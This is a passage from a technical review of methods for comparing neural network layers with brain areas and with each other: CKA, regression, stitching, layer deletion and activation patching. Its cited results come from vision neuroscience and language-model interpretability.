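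In both human datasets, activity from every area gave the best results when it entered a late layer. This held even for V1, which one dataset separates from the other early areas. In the macaques, V4 and IT also worked best at late layers. But when Sexton and Love applied the usual regression to the same macaque recordings, predicting neural activity from the layers, they found the familiar match of earlier area to earlier layer and later area to later layer. Chun found the same order with CKA, even after correcting for small samples.

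Both results can be true of the same recordings. Suppose edges account for 90% of the variance in an area's activity and object category for the other 10%. Regression matches the area with an early layer that represents only edges, because that layer can predict 90% of the variance, while a late layer that represents only category can predict 10%. But W can filter out the edge signal and amplify the category signal, so the same activity can drive the late layer well.

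The translation alone does not explain VGG-16's performance. Standard classifiers that Sexton and Love trained directly on the fMRI data performed at chance, probably because one dataset had only two photographs per class and the other only eight. VGG-16 had learned its categories from a much larger collection. It could even recognise a category, such as horses, when the researchers had left all pictures of that category out of the data used to fit W.

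### Are late layers easier to drive?

The toy example explains why a late layer could work, but not why an early one should fail. If the recordings contained everything that an early layer needs, W could reproduce that layer and the rest of the network would extract the category as usual. Poor results at early layers suggest that the recordings lack some of the detail those layers need. The first layer of VGG-16 has 262,144 activations for the 64-by-64-pixel images used here, while fMRI blurs together the activity of many neurons.

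Sexton and Love reply that claims of correspondence require good data. If V1 recordings cannot drive an early layer, nobody has shown that V1 does what that layer does. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not show that V1 corresponds to a late layer. A blurred recording of an early stage might give the same result if it contained some category information.

Another objection is that translation errors introduced early pass through more layers and so could grow more. To test this, Sexton and Love added random noise to one convolutional layer at a time, with a standard deviation four times that of each unit's normal activations, and measured the disturbance in the last convolutional layer. Noise added just before that layer caused much more error than noise added earlier, so the network tended to remove errors rather than amplify them.

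This answers the objection for random noise, but translation errors may be correlated across units. If a later unit averages 100 inputs with independent errors of size 1, the typical error in the average is 0.1, but if all 100 inputs share the same error, the error in the average is still 1. An fMRI recording that misses fine detail could produce shared errors, because every unit that depends on that detail would be wrong in a related way.

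Sexton and Love also ran the procedure on the images, summarising each one's pixels in 1,200 numbers. These summaries worked best at the earliest layers, so the method does not always favour late ones. But the pixel data had no measurement noise, so a closer control would be to take activations from an early layer of a second network, blur them and add noise until they were as unreliable as the V1 recordings. If the degraded activations also worked best at late layers, the V1 result would be weak evidence of which stage V1 belongs to.

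Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, credit the experiment with testing whether brain activity is useful for a task, which similarity scores cannot test. But they note that the result depends on the translation, and that the "behaviour" is only a label from the network. They also note that it conflicts with a 2019 experiment by Bashivan and colleagues, who used the V4-like layer of a network to design images that drove chosen neurons in macaque V4 beyond their usual maximum. That result supports the conventional match between V4 and a middle layer. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the mechanism remains underdetermined, and suggest building networks around an explicit hypothesis about which layer represents which area.

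The conflict is smaller if V4 carries two kinds of signal. Bashivan and colleagues needed a layer that captures what makes V4 neurons fire, whereas Sexton and Love needed only the part of V4 activity that helps VGG-16 name an object. What helps VGG-16 may differ from what helps a person. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* compared network layers with fMRI responses and with people's reaction times when they categorised scenes. Intermediate layers, not late ones, best explained what the fMRI responses and reaction times had in common.

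### Category information that arrives by feedback

Sexton and Love think that early areas contain category information because IT sends it back to them. If so, the first wave of activity should travel from V4 to IT, but category information should appear in IT before it reaches V4.

To test this, they divided the macaque recordings into 10-millisecond steps and measured how many times the neurons fired in each step and how well their activity could drive a late layer of VGG-16. They then used Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past improves a prediction of another area's present beyond what the second area's own past provides. At first, V4 predicted IT when they measured firing, but IT predicted V4 when they measured the ability to drive the network. Later, prediction worked in both directions for both measures.

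The timing fits the feedback account, but both areas could drive the network from about 70 milliseconds after the image appeared, so the evidence for their order comes from the statistical analysis rather than a visible delay. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) warns that two variables can be statistically related because both depend on a third. Here, another area might send category information to IT slightly before sending it to V4. Differences in noise could also mislead. If both areas carried the same signal at the same time but the V4 measurements were noisier, IT's past could predict V4 better than V4's own past did.

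*Differential destinations, dynamics, and functions of high- and low-order features* (Hou, He and Zhang, 2026) provides independent evidence that category information can reach V1 by feedback. The researchers showed 18 people pairs of unfamiliar objects away from the centre of their vision and asked whether the objects in each pair were identical. No object appeared at the centre, yet the researchers could decode the objects' category from the part of V1 that represents it. They could do so from the deep and superficial cell layers, where feedback arrives, but not from the middle layer.

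In a second experiment, the objects appeared at the centre while people attended to the colour of a fixation point. Central V1 then contained information about the objects' orientation, but the researchers detected none about their category. MEG recordings from the first task suggested that the feedback emerged about 200 milliseconds after the objects appeared. People performed better when the category feedback, but not the orientation feedback, was stronger.

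This makes Sexton and Love's explanation more plausible, although it does not show that feedback produced the V1 result in their data, which came from people looking directly at ordinary photographs. Feedback would also be compatible with a serial first pass, in which V1 could process edges, pass its results forward through V4 to IT, and receive category information afterwards. fMRI would mix the first pass with the feedback because it adds up activity over seconds. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, written by researchers from both sides of the debate over top-down processing, describes the algorithm the brain uses as unknown.

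### Networks trained on brain activity

A network trained to recognise objects may develop a hierarchy because its task or design favours one, whether or not a hierarchy helps to predict brain activity. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) therefore trained networks to predict brain activity directly. They reasoned that if accurate prediction requires a hierarchy, any accurate network whose design allows one should learn it.

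They distinguish three kinds of hierarchy. In a compositional hierarchy, later representations take more nonlinear steps to compute than earlier ones. In an entailment hierarchy, the earlier representations are necessary steps towards the later ones. In an integration hierarchy, later representations combine information from larger parts of the image.

One kind of hierarchy can occur without the others. If one branch of a network computes its result in one step and a separate branch takes three, the two results form a compositional hierarchy, but there is no entailment if the longer branch never computes what the shorter one does. A small filter and a large filter applied directly to the same image form an integration hierarchy, although each takes one step and neither depends on the other.

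The training data came from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times, during fMRI. St-Yves and colleagues trained one network with a single branch to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together, and another with four branches that each learned to predict one area independently. The prediction for each voxel could draw on layers at any depth in its branch, so training could determine which depth mattered.

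The two designs predicted the brain about equally well. Each gave the better prediction for roughly half the voxels in V1 to V3, and the multi-branch network gave the better prediction for 68% of the voxels in V4. That network had more adjustable parameters, but neither design had a clear advantage once the researchers equalised the networks' capacity.

St-Yves and colleagues tested for a compositional hierarchy by measuring how much of a network's accuracy came from the lower half of its layers and could not be replaced by the upper half. This share should fall from V1 to V4 if later areas need more steps. To test for entailment, they froze a network trained on one area and fitted only a new readout to predict another. If V4's representation builds on V1's, a network trained on V4 should predict V1 well, but one trained on V1 should predict V4 poorly. Before running this test on the single-branch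 network, they copied its predictions for each area into separate networks so that they could test both designs the same way.

| Kind of hierarchy | Measurement | Single branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Share of accuracy that only the lower layers provide | Falls from about 60% in V1 to 30% in V4 | About 75% in V1 to V3 and over 90% in V4 |
| Entailment | Asymmetry of transfer between areas (1 is complete, 0 is none) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
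| Integration | Size of the image region that affects the prediction | Grows from V1 to V4 | Grows from V1 to V4 |

Only the single-branch network learned all three hierarchies, so predicting V1 to V4 at this level of accuracy does not require serial stages. The two networks' predictions were also highly correlated, which shows that a network with serial stages and one without them can differ very little in output.

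The brain may still have such stages. Deleting the V1 branch of the multi-branch network would leave its predictions for V4 unchanged, whereas inactivating V1 in a brain greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. St-Yves and colleagues cite this difference as a reason not to draw anatomical conclusions from either network. They also ran the transfer test on the brain recordings and found no asymmetry, but they caution that noise makes that result hard to interpret.

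The branches also all received the image through the same two layers, which the researchers had copied from AlexNet and kept fixed, so the experiment did not test whether a shared first step is necessary. The networks explained between 37% and 78% of the variance that any model could explain, depending on the person and area, and a hierarchy might help explain the rest. A hierarchy might also matter mainly in the first moments after an image appears, before feedback arrives. St-Yves and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with recordings fast enough to isolate that period.

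### Newer evidence on order and content

*A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues, 2025) examines both the order of visual stages and what they represent in tree shrews, small mammals closely related to primates. The researchers recorded from neurons in five visual areas of the cortex and one region beneath it. As in primates, neurons further along the pathway generally responded to larger parts of the visual field and took longer to respond. But V2, the second area, already represented objects in detail. The researchers could identify objects from V2 activity about as accurately as from activity in macaque posterior IT, and more accurately than from any later area in the tree shrew.

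AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers best explained activity in V2, and its sixth best explained activity in the areas at the front of the pathway. But the sixth layer's features were easier to decode from V2 than from the front areas. An area can therefore contain more advanced information than its best-matching layer suggests. Responses in the front areas were less consistent from one presentation to the next, which may partly explain why decoding worked better from V2.

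Lanfranchi and colleagues conclude that the tree shrew has a shallower hierarchy. Their results are good evidence that object coding can appear after fewer areas than in primates, but they do not show that the computation takes fewer steps. V2 could perform several steps through connections among its own neurons, as the researchers suggest. They also found signs of feedback. Responses to natural textures and to matched noise diverged after 45 milliseconds in V2 and after 90 milliseconds in V1, even though V1 started responding first.

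*Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (Jacques, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of stages in humans more directly. The researchers recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 140 people who watched a rapid series of pictures in which every fifth picture was a face. Selectivity for faces increased from the back of the brain towards the front. The researchers detected no response to other objects at 18% of the face-selective sites in the occipital lobe, compared with 51% of those in the anterior temporal lobe.

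This selectivity began at about 100 milliseconds everywhere, whereas a serial hierarchy predicts that it should also appear later towards the front. Across four ways of estimating the onset, the medians for the three main regions differed by no more than about 15 milliseconds, and in 10 of 12 comparisons the data favoured practically equal timing by a factor of more than three. This counts against a long chain of face-processing stages in these regions. It bears less on earlier processing in areas such as V1, which Jacques and colleagues accept may be sequential. Delays of a few milliseconds would also be hard to detect.

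Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, tested only whether information about a simple visual feature is present. They showed two macaques striped patterns tilted 45 degrees to the left or right and tried to decode the tilt from fMRI. Accuracy was about 66% in V1 and between 57% and 64% in the two parts of IT, compared with 50% by chance. Within IT, the voxels that responded to faces, bodies and objects alike carried more orientation information than those that preferred one category. The second-to-last layers of several image classifiers showed a similar pattern.

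A simple feature in an area or layer is therefore poor evidence that the area or layer belongs to an early stage. But fMRI cannot show when the orientation signal reached IT, and decoding the signal does not show that later areas use it. The signal may have come directly from early areas, as Karami and colleagues propose, or passed through every area in between.

Brain scans of babies provide evidence about the order in which visual areas develop, which may differ from the order in which those areas process an image. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used fMRI and RSA to study 101 two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories. High-level features were already present across the ventral stream. As in adults, early visual areas best matched early layers of AlexNet, and higher ventral areas best matched deep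 layers.

Category structure appeared in the infants' higher ventral areas but not in their lateral object-selective cortex, which researchers usually place earlier in the processing order. The ventral areas evidently do not need adult-like category representations in the lateral cortex to have their own, but they may still depend on input from it. Responses in the lateral cortex were also inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.03 compared with 0.96 in adults. O'Doherty and colleagues argue that poor recordings did not cause this, because the basic signal quality there was similar to that in early visual cortex.

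### Lessons for artificial networks

The experiments with brain data raise a problem that also applies to comparisons between artificial layers, which is that two systems can share variance that neither uses. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle demonstrate this in *Representation with a capital ‘R’* with two regression models that predicted responses in one person's fusiform face area from the same layer of AlexNet. One model could use any combination of units, while the other favoured a small number of units and allowed no negative weights. Both predicted responses to new images about equally well.

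For each regression model, Prince and colleagues then removed the 1% of the AlexNet layer's units with the largest weights and measured how much recognition worsened for each of 1,000 classes. The two sets of losses correlated at only 0.149, so the two models explained the brain area equally well but gave the most weight to units that mattered for recognizing different classes. A CKA map can be ambiguous in the same way. Researchers can address this with stitching, which adapts Sexton and Love's method to two artificial networks.

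Artificial networks remove one of the complications, because an early layer cannot receive anything from a later one during a single pass through a feedforward network. Any category information in the early layer's activations was either already in the input or computed by that point in the network.

The wiring of artificial networks is also known, but that is not enough to determine how the computation is organised. St-Yves and colleagues' multi-branch network shows that independent computations can produce outputs that resemble those of a serial one. Similarly, layer 20 of a residual network might compute a feature from the original input in a single nonlinear step, without using anything the previous 19 layers added. Counting layers would then greatly overestimate the number of steps used to compute the feature.

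Researchers who call a network hierarchical should therefore say which property they mean. If later layers of a language model draw on more of the text, the model has an integration hierarchy, and researchers can test for this by changing distant words and measuring how much each layer's activations change. Testing for entailment, where later layers need the results of earlier ones, calls for an intervention.

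## Deleting, swapping and stitching layers

Researchers can test whether geometric blocks behave as functional stages by deleting, swapping or stitching layers and measuring how the output changes.

### Robust middle layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, running the later layer first, throughout eight language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but interfering with the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in some models. Interfering with the middle layers did far less damage.

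Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. The structure of a residual network helps to explain this. In Kim and Lim's notation, where δᵢⱼ is the part of layer j's update that exists only because of layer i, two neighbouring layers turn a state h into

h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h) + δᵢⱼ

Deleting layer i removes gᵢ(h) and δᵢⱼ. Swapping layers i and j keeps gᵢ(h) and gⱼ(h), and only replaces δᵢⱼ with δⱼᵢ, the part of layer i's update that exists because layer j now acts first. If the two layers work independently, both δ terms are zero and the swap has no effect, even if the network needs both layers. Robustness to swapping is therefore evidence that neighbouring layers depend little on each other's results.

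Lad and colleagues also found blocks in the models' CKA maps, and took them as a sign that neighbouring layers share a type of computation. They propose four stages, for which they have several other kinds of evidence:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence besides CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine the tokens of a word or name | Deletions and swaps do severe damage, and attention focuses on nearby tokens |
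| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | Simple classifiers identify word senses best in the middle layers, but next-token predictions decoded there are still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common, and the feed-forward updates grow |

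Deleting and swapping layers distinguishes the ends of the network from the middle, but not feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because both stages take place in the middle layers, which are robust to these changes. The evidence for the boundary between those two stages comes from decoded predictions and neuron counts.

A different intervention gives some evidence that the later stages exist. When Lad and colleagues ran a group of five layers twice, the model's predictions became more confident if the group came from the second half of the network. This fits the idea that late layers sharpen a prediction, although a gradual change in what the layers do would have the same effect. The researchers present the four stages as a hypothesis and say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

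They swapped every pair of neighbouring layers, so their data could show whether a swap across the edge of a CKA block does more damage than a swap inside it. They do not make that comparison when they discuss the blocks.

### Similarity and dependence between two layers

Kim and Lim compared CKA directly with δ in seven language models. For each pair of layers, they divided the size of δ by the size of the later layer's actual update:

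coordination = ‖gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)‖ / ‖gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h))‖

If layer j writes (3, 4) when layer i has acted and (3, 0) when it has not, δ is (0, 4) and the coordination is 4/5, or 0.8.

In all seven models, pairs of layers with higher CKA tended to have lower coordination. We would expect this if some layers change the residual stream very little. The states before and after such a layer are almost identical, which makes CKA high. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input as that layer did, which usually makes δ small. But the correlations were moderate at best, so many pairs did not fit the pattern.

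Kim and Lim then removed pairs of neighbouring layers and measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Rank correlation of CKA with coordination | Perplexity of the intact model | Without the most similar pair | Without the least similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
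| Pythia-410M | −0.52 | 34.7 | 68.2 | 139.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.66 | 30.4 | 76.3 | 233.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.39 | 26.1 | 50.8 | 216.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.54 | 22.0 | 36.4 | 141.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.19 | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.48 | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 |
| Amber-7B | −0.48 | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 |

In six of the models, removing the most similar pair did less damage than removing the least similar pair. In Amber-7B it did more damage, and this was also true when Kim and Lim removed three or four layers at a time.

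The success in the other six models may be largely due to depth. In every model, the least similar pair was layers 1 and 2 or layers 2 and 3. Early layers are often unusual and important, so a researcher who just avoided deleting them would also have done well. Across the blocks that Kim and Lim removed, CKA and damage had rank correlations between −0.44 and −0.81 in the Pythia and OLMo models, but a shared trend with depth could explain much of that too. A stricter test would be whether CKA predicts the damage among the middle layers alone.

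Coordination did not always predict the damage either. In Pythia-1B, removing layers 1 and 2, the pair with the lowest coordination, raised perplexity to 233.1, while removing the pair with the highest coordination raised it to 90.6. Coordination measures only δ, but deleting a layer also removes the update it would have made anyway.

Protein language models provide some evidence that similarity tracks more than depth. These models learn from amino acid sequences roughly as ordinary language models learn from text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 such models from seven families. They skipped one layer at a time at some positions in a sequence, measured how much the later layers changed at other positions, and presented the results alongside CKA maps.

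In most models, the late layers were highly similar and skipping one of them had little effect. In ESM3, the most similar layers were mainly the earliest ones, and skipping these had the weakest effects. CKA therefore identified the right region even in this unusual model. But Siji and colleagues compared the maps by eye and do not report a correlation. Their method also makes late layers look less important than they are, because a skipped layer can affect other positions only through attention in later layers. Skipping the last layer therefore cannot affect other positions, however much that layer matters for the output.

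### Effects that need three or more layers

Some computations appear only when three or more layers act together. Suppose a model has to judge the sentiment of "not bad". Layer 1 writes +1 to an empty neuron if the phrase contains a negation and −1 otherwise. Layer 2 writes +1 to another neuron for "bad" and −1 for "good". Layer 3 multiplies the two numbers and writes the result to a third neuron, where +1 means positive.

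If layer 1 or layer 2 is missing, its neuron stays at zero and so does the product. Starting from an empty state, layer 3 therefore writes nothing when only one of them has acted. Every pair of layers has a δ of zero, although the sentiment depends on all three.

Kim and Lim isolate this kind of effect by adding and subtracting the results of running different subsets of the layers:

U₁₂₃ = F₁₂₃ − (F₁₂ + F₁₃ + F₂₃) + (F₁ + F₂ + F₃) − F₀

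Here F₁₂ is the state after only layers 1 and 2 have acted, F₀ is the original state, and the other terms follow the same pattern. In the example, the negation and adjective neurons cancel, leaving only the sentiment. A similarity map cannot contain this information, because each score compares two states and none measures what happens when a third layer is missing.

Trained models have many such effects. The average size of the three-layer component, relative to the last layer's update, rose from 0.11–0.21 in the earliest versions of the seven models to 0.36–0.74 in the final versions. For groups of six layers, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because the component combines updates from several hypothetical runs.

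To test whether these components matter, Kim and Lim subtracted them from the residual stream and, for comparison, subtracted a random vector of the same size. Subtracting the joint component did more damage in every case. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the three-layer component multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector only doubled it. In Amber-7B, the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

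This is good evidence that the joint components affect predictions, but a random vector is a weak control. Most random directions probably have little effect on later layers, so removing almost any real part of a layer's update might do more damage than removing a random vector. A better control would be to remove an equally large part of the update that does not depend on the earlier layers.

### Removing layers that look alike

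Removing layers makes a model smaller and faster, and many compression methods use similarity to choose which layers to remove. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) describes a method for robot-control models that always keeps the first layer of each CKA block and considers the others for removal. If the method works well, the layers in a block may be partly interchangeable.

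Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, divided the layers of each of 13 language models into groups, using the similarities between all pairs of layers. They kept one layer from each group and briefly retrained what was left. With half the layers removed, 12 of the 13 models had lower perplexity than after pruning with ShortGPT, which ranks layers individually and removes those that change their input least. In one model, grouping layers this way also worked better than dividing them into runs of consecutive layers.

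The results show that similarity can help with compression, but they are weaker evidence about stages because the retraining could repair damage from the removal. Also, Usama and Jung used CKA to form the groups in only four of the models, and used cosine similarity in the rest.

If the layers in a group did the same job, it shouldn't matter which one is kept. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, perplexity was 35.25 when they kept the layer that changed its input most, and 449.88 when they kept the layer most similar to the rest of its group. The layers were evidently not interchangeable, even after retraining, although these groups were formed using cosine similarity.

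CKA can also group layers that are far apart. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first three layers and the last nine formed one group. Early layers have to interpret the input and late layers have to produce the output, so it is hard to see this group as one stage. Usama and Jung emphasise that 125 pairs of non-neighbouring layers in this model had a CKA of at least 0.8, compared with 26 pairs of neighbours. But a network of 28 layers has 351 non-neighbouring pairs and only 27 neighbouring ones, so neighbours are still far more likely to be similar (96% of pairs, compared with 36% of non-neighbouring pairs).

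Trained models also contain essential layers that barely change their input. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed individual layers from three language models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The amount by which a layer changed its input, measured by cosine similarity, correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo (absolute values). Layer 16 of OLMo seemed unimportant by this measure, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average.

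They also prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For any dataset with distinct inputs, there is a transformer that answers every question correctly, but gets every one wrong without the layer that changes its input least. That layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in directions that do not affect the answer. The theorem concerns cosine similarity, but the same kind of tiny change can leave CKA close to 1.

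### Similar states after a collapse

A model can keep similar representations after it has lost the ability to do its task. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed half the layers from three language models, and the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed. The researchers then used CKA to compare the remaining layers with those of the original models. In Llama3-8B, the last remaining layer was most similar to layer 24 of the original 32, which suggests that the shortened model still did most of the processing that leads to an answer.

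That comparison averaged the activations over all tokens. When the researchers used only the token at which the model gives its answer, the last remaining layer was most similar to layer 9. So CKA could detect the failure, but only when computed at that token.

Shi and colleagues looked for stages by decoding each layer's activations into scores for the possible answers. They subtracted the highest score among the wrong answers from the right answer's score. This margin was negative in the early layers and turned positive at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. They call the layers before this point the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase.

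Removing layers from the decisive phase did little harm. When the researchers went on to remove layers from the silent phase, the margin stayed negative to the end of the network and accuracy collapsed. In models with a later transition, the researchers could remove a smaller share of layers before the collapse (a correlation of −0.96).

The order of the deletions complicates this result. The procedure mostly removed layers from the decisive phase first, so the model had already lost much of its depth before the procedure reached the silent phase. A noise experiment partly addresses this concern, since small amounts of noise in the silent phase destroyed the margin, while the decisive phase withstood larger amounts.

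The two phases are better candidates for functional stages than most CKA blocks, because their boundary marks a change in what the model can do and the layers on either side respond differently to interventions. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and a model generating free text may not have a single decision point.

### Stitching networks together

Stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can use a representation from another. Researchers train only the small map that joins the two parts. They usually call the two representations compatible if the combined network is at least as accurate as the second network alone.

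The same method could test a proposed stage within one network, by using a linear map to connect the layer before a block directly to the layer after it. If this did not affect the output on new inputs, the block would be doing little more than a single linear step could.

Successful stitching is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it seems. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image classifier to recognise handwritten digits by their shape and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They assigned one colour to each digit, then connected the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task. The combined network classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no shapes.

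The researchers then replaced the front network's activations with random noise scattered around ten random points, one for each digit. Stitching still worked. The trained map only has to move each cluster to a place where the later layers give the right label, so it can succeed whatever the clusters originally represented.

Stitching can succeed between layers at very different depths, so a successful stitch does not show that two layers belong to the same stage. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found unexpectedly high accuracy when they stitched small ResNets together. According to Smith and colleagues, this held even when activations from a late layer of one network entered a much earlier layer of the other. A late layer has already separated the classes, so the stitching map may only need to give the early layer a recognisable example of each class.

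Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the first network represents the noise and the image almost identically. They then train the map on these artificial inputs to reproduce the second network's own responses to them.

Suppose the first network recognises ships by the blue water and the second by the shape of the hull. An artificial input can have the blue that the first network relies on but no hull. The second network will not respond to it as a ship, so the map learns the wrong target and the combined network fails on real photographs. If both networks rely on the same features, the second network should respond to the artificial input much as it does to the original image, and the map should work.

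The researchers tried this with one network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another trained on copies in which added pixels revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, the networks seemed compatible in the deep layers, even when the researchers trained the map to reproduce the second network's activations instead of to predict the correct labels. With the artificial inputs, agreement fell to chance.

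Athanasiadis and colleagues also computed CKA on artificial inputs of this kind. This revealed differences that ordinary CKA had missed, but the results could still differ considerably from those of the stricter stitching test. Some disagreement is expected, because CKA gives most weight to the largest components, while stitching depends on what the later layers can use. The researchers acknowledge that no perfect measure of functional similarity exists to check either method against. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the test would work on language models.

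### How ablation can mislead

Deleting a layer gives later layers unusual inputs, which can make the deleted layer seem more important than it is. Suppose a layer adds 5 to a neuron for every input, and the next layer was trained to work with that constant. The layer that adds 5 provides no information about the input, yet deleting it could ruin the output. Replacing the update with its average over many inputs would avoid the problem in this case, because the average is also 5. Lad and colleagues removed updates completely to make the deletions easier to compare with their swaps. They think deleting the network's first layer is so harmful partly because it pushes the rest of the network outside its normal range.

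Kim and Lim's measure has the same weakness. To calculate δ, they have to run a layer on a state without an earlier update, and they acknowledge that such states are artificial. A large δ shows that layer j responds to the loss of layer i's update, but layer j may not normally use the information in that update.

Ablation can also make a layer seem less important than it is, because other layers may compensate. If two layers can each supply the subject of a sentence to a later layer, deleting either one may leave the output unchanged, even though deleting both makes the model fail. Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are so robust partly because of such overlapping pathways and partly because later layers correct earlier errors. Researchers can look for these backups by also deleting layers in groups, although larger deletions produce less natural states.

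The effect of deleting a layer also depends on the task. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics problems but reduced it by about 6% on the programming tasks. An average over many tasks could hide a stage that only some of them need.

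## Locating a particular computation

Researchers also use similarity scores to support narrower claims, such as that a language model follows an instruction or compares two numbers in certain layers. They often run one network under two conditions, such as with and without an instruction, and compare the two sets of activations at each layer. Low similarity at a layer shows that the activations differ there, but the computation that caused the difference may have happened in a much earlier layer.

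### Onset and persistence

Suppose a 30-layer transformer answers the same questions in conditions A and B. Through the end of layer 7, its activations are identical in both conditions and have four principal components, each with variance 1. In condition B only, layer 8 writes a fifth component of variance 2, unrelated to the others. Layers 9 to 30 do not use what layer 8 wrote, and each adds a new component of variance 1 that is identical in both conditions.

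From layer 8 onward, CKA between the two conditions is

CKA = √(S / (S + 4))

Here S is the sum of the squared variances of the shared components, and 4 is the squared variance of the difference. S is 4 after layer 8 and grows by 1 with each later layer.

| After layer | CKA between the conditions |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.93 |

The difference begins at layer 8, where the score drops. Later scores stay lower because the residual stream carries the difference forward. A researcher who counted every layer below 0.95 as affected would include all 23 layers from 8 to 30, although only layer 8 responds to the condition. The gradual recovery is also misleading, because the difference is just as large at layer 30 as at layer 8 but has been diluted by the shared components.

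A layer can also score low even though it performs a real computation. If layer 20 used the difference to compute an answer and wrote the result as a small component in condition B only, CKA would barely change. Comparing each layer's update across the conditions would reveal this, because only layers 8 and 20 add something different. In a real transformer, though, most later updates would differ slightly, since each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it.

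CKA can even miss the layer where a computation starts. If layer 8 adds the same vector to every input's representation in condition B, centring removes that vector and CKA stays at 1, however large the vector is.

In a language model, a difference that appears at one token may have come from another token. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, gave three Llama models pairs of prompts that differed only in a keyword. For example, a prompt listed "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron", and the keyword determined which value the model should return. They patched the keyword's activations, copying them from one run into the other, and counted how often the answer switched. It switched often when they patched early layers but hardly ever after a certain depth. They call this depth the onset of instruction following. In the largest model, patching the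 last token of the prompt switched the answer only after that depth.

These results show that information about the keyword has reached other tokens by the onset. But the model could produce the same pattern by copying the word "fruit" to the last token and looking up the value later. The onset came at about the same depth in one-step and two-step tasks, which fits this explanation, since the model has to copy the keyword in both cases. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) notes of a similar experiment that early patching at the tokens that differ comes close to replacing the words in the prompt, so the strong effect in early layers is not evidence that those layers process the instruction.

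### Patching the layers that change most

The best evidence that a drop in similarity can identify layers that matter comes from *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026), which tested 20 system prompts on 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt is text that tells a model how to behave before it receives the user's question. Using 100 questions, Usama and Chang computed CKA at every layer between activations with and without the system prompt, and called a layer affected if its average CKA was below 0.95. The share of affected layers ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

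They then gave each model ten requests for Python code, with a system prompt, and replaced the activations at five layers with those from a run without the system prompt. They did this for the five layers with the lowest CKA and, separately, for the five with the highest. They measured the change in the fraction of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if this change was more than 0.01 larger for the low-CKA layers than for the high-CKA layers.

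Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, the change was above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers. If the two sets of layers were interchangeable, each model would pass at most half the time, and the probability of 16 or more passes would be at most about 1 in 7,000. This calculation assumes the models are independent, although six belong to the same family, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

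Part of the agreement may be built into the test, however. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) writes the effect of a patch as

M(a + δ) − M(a)

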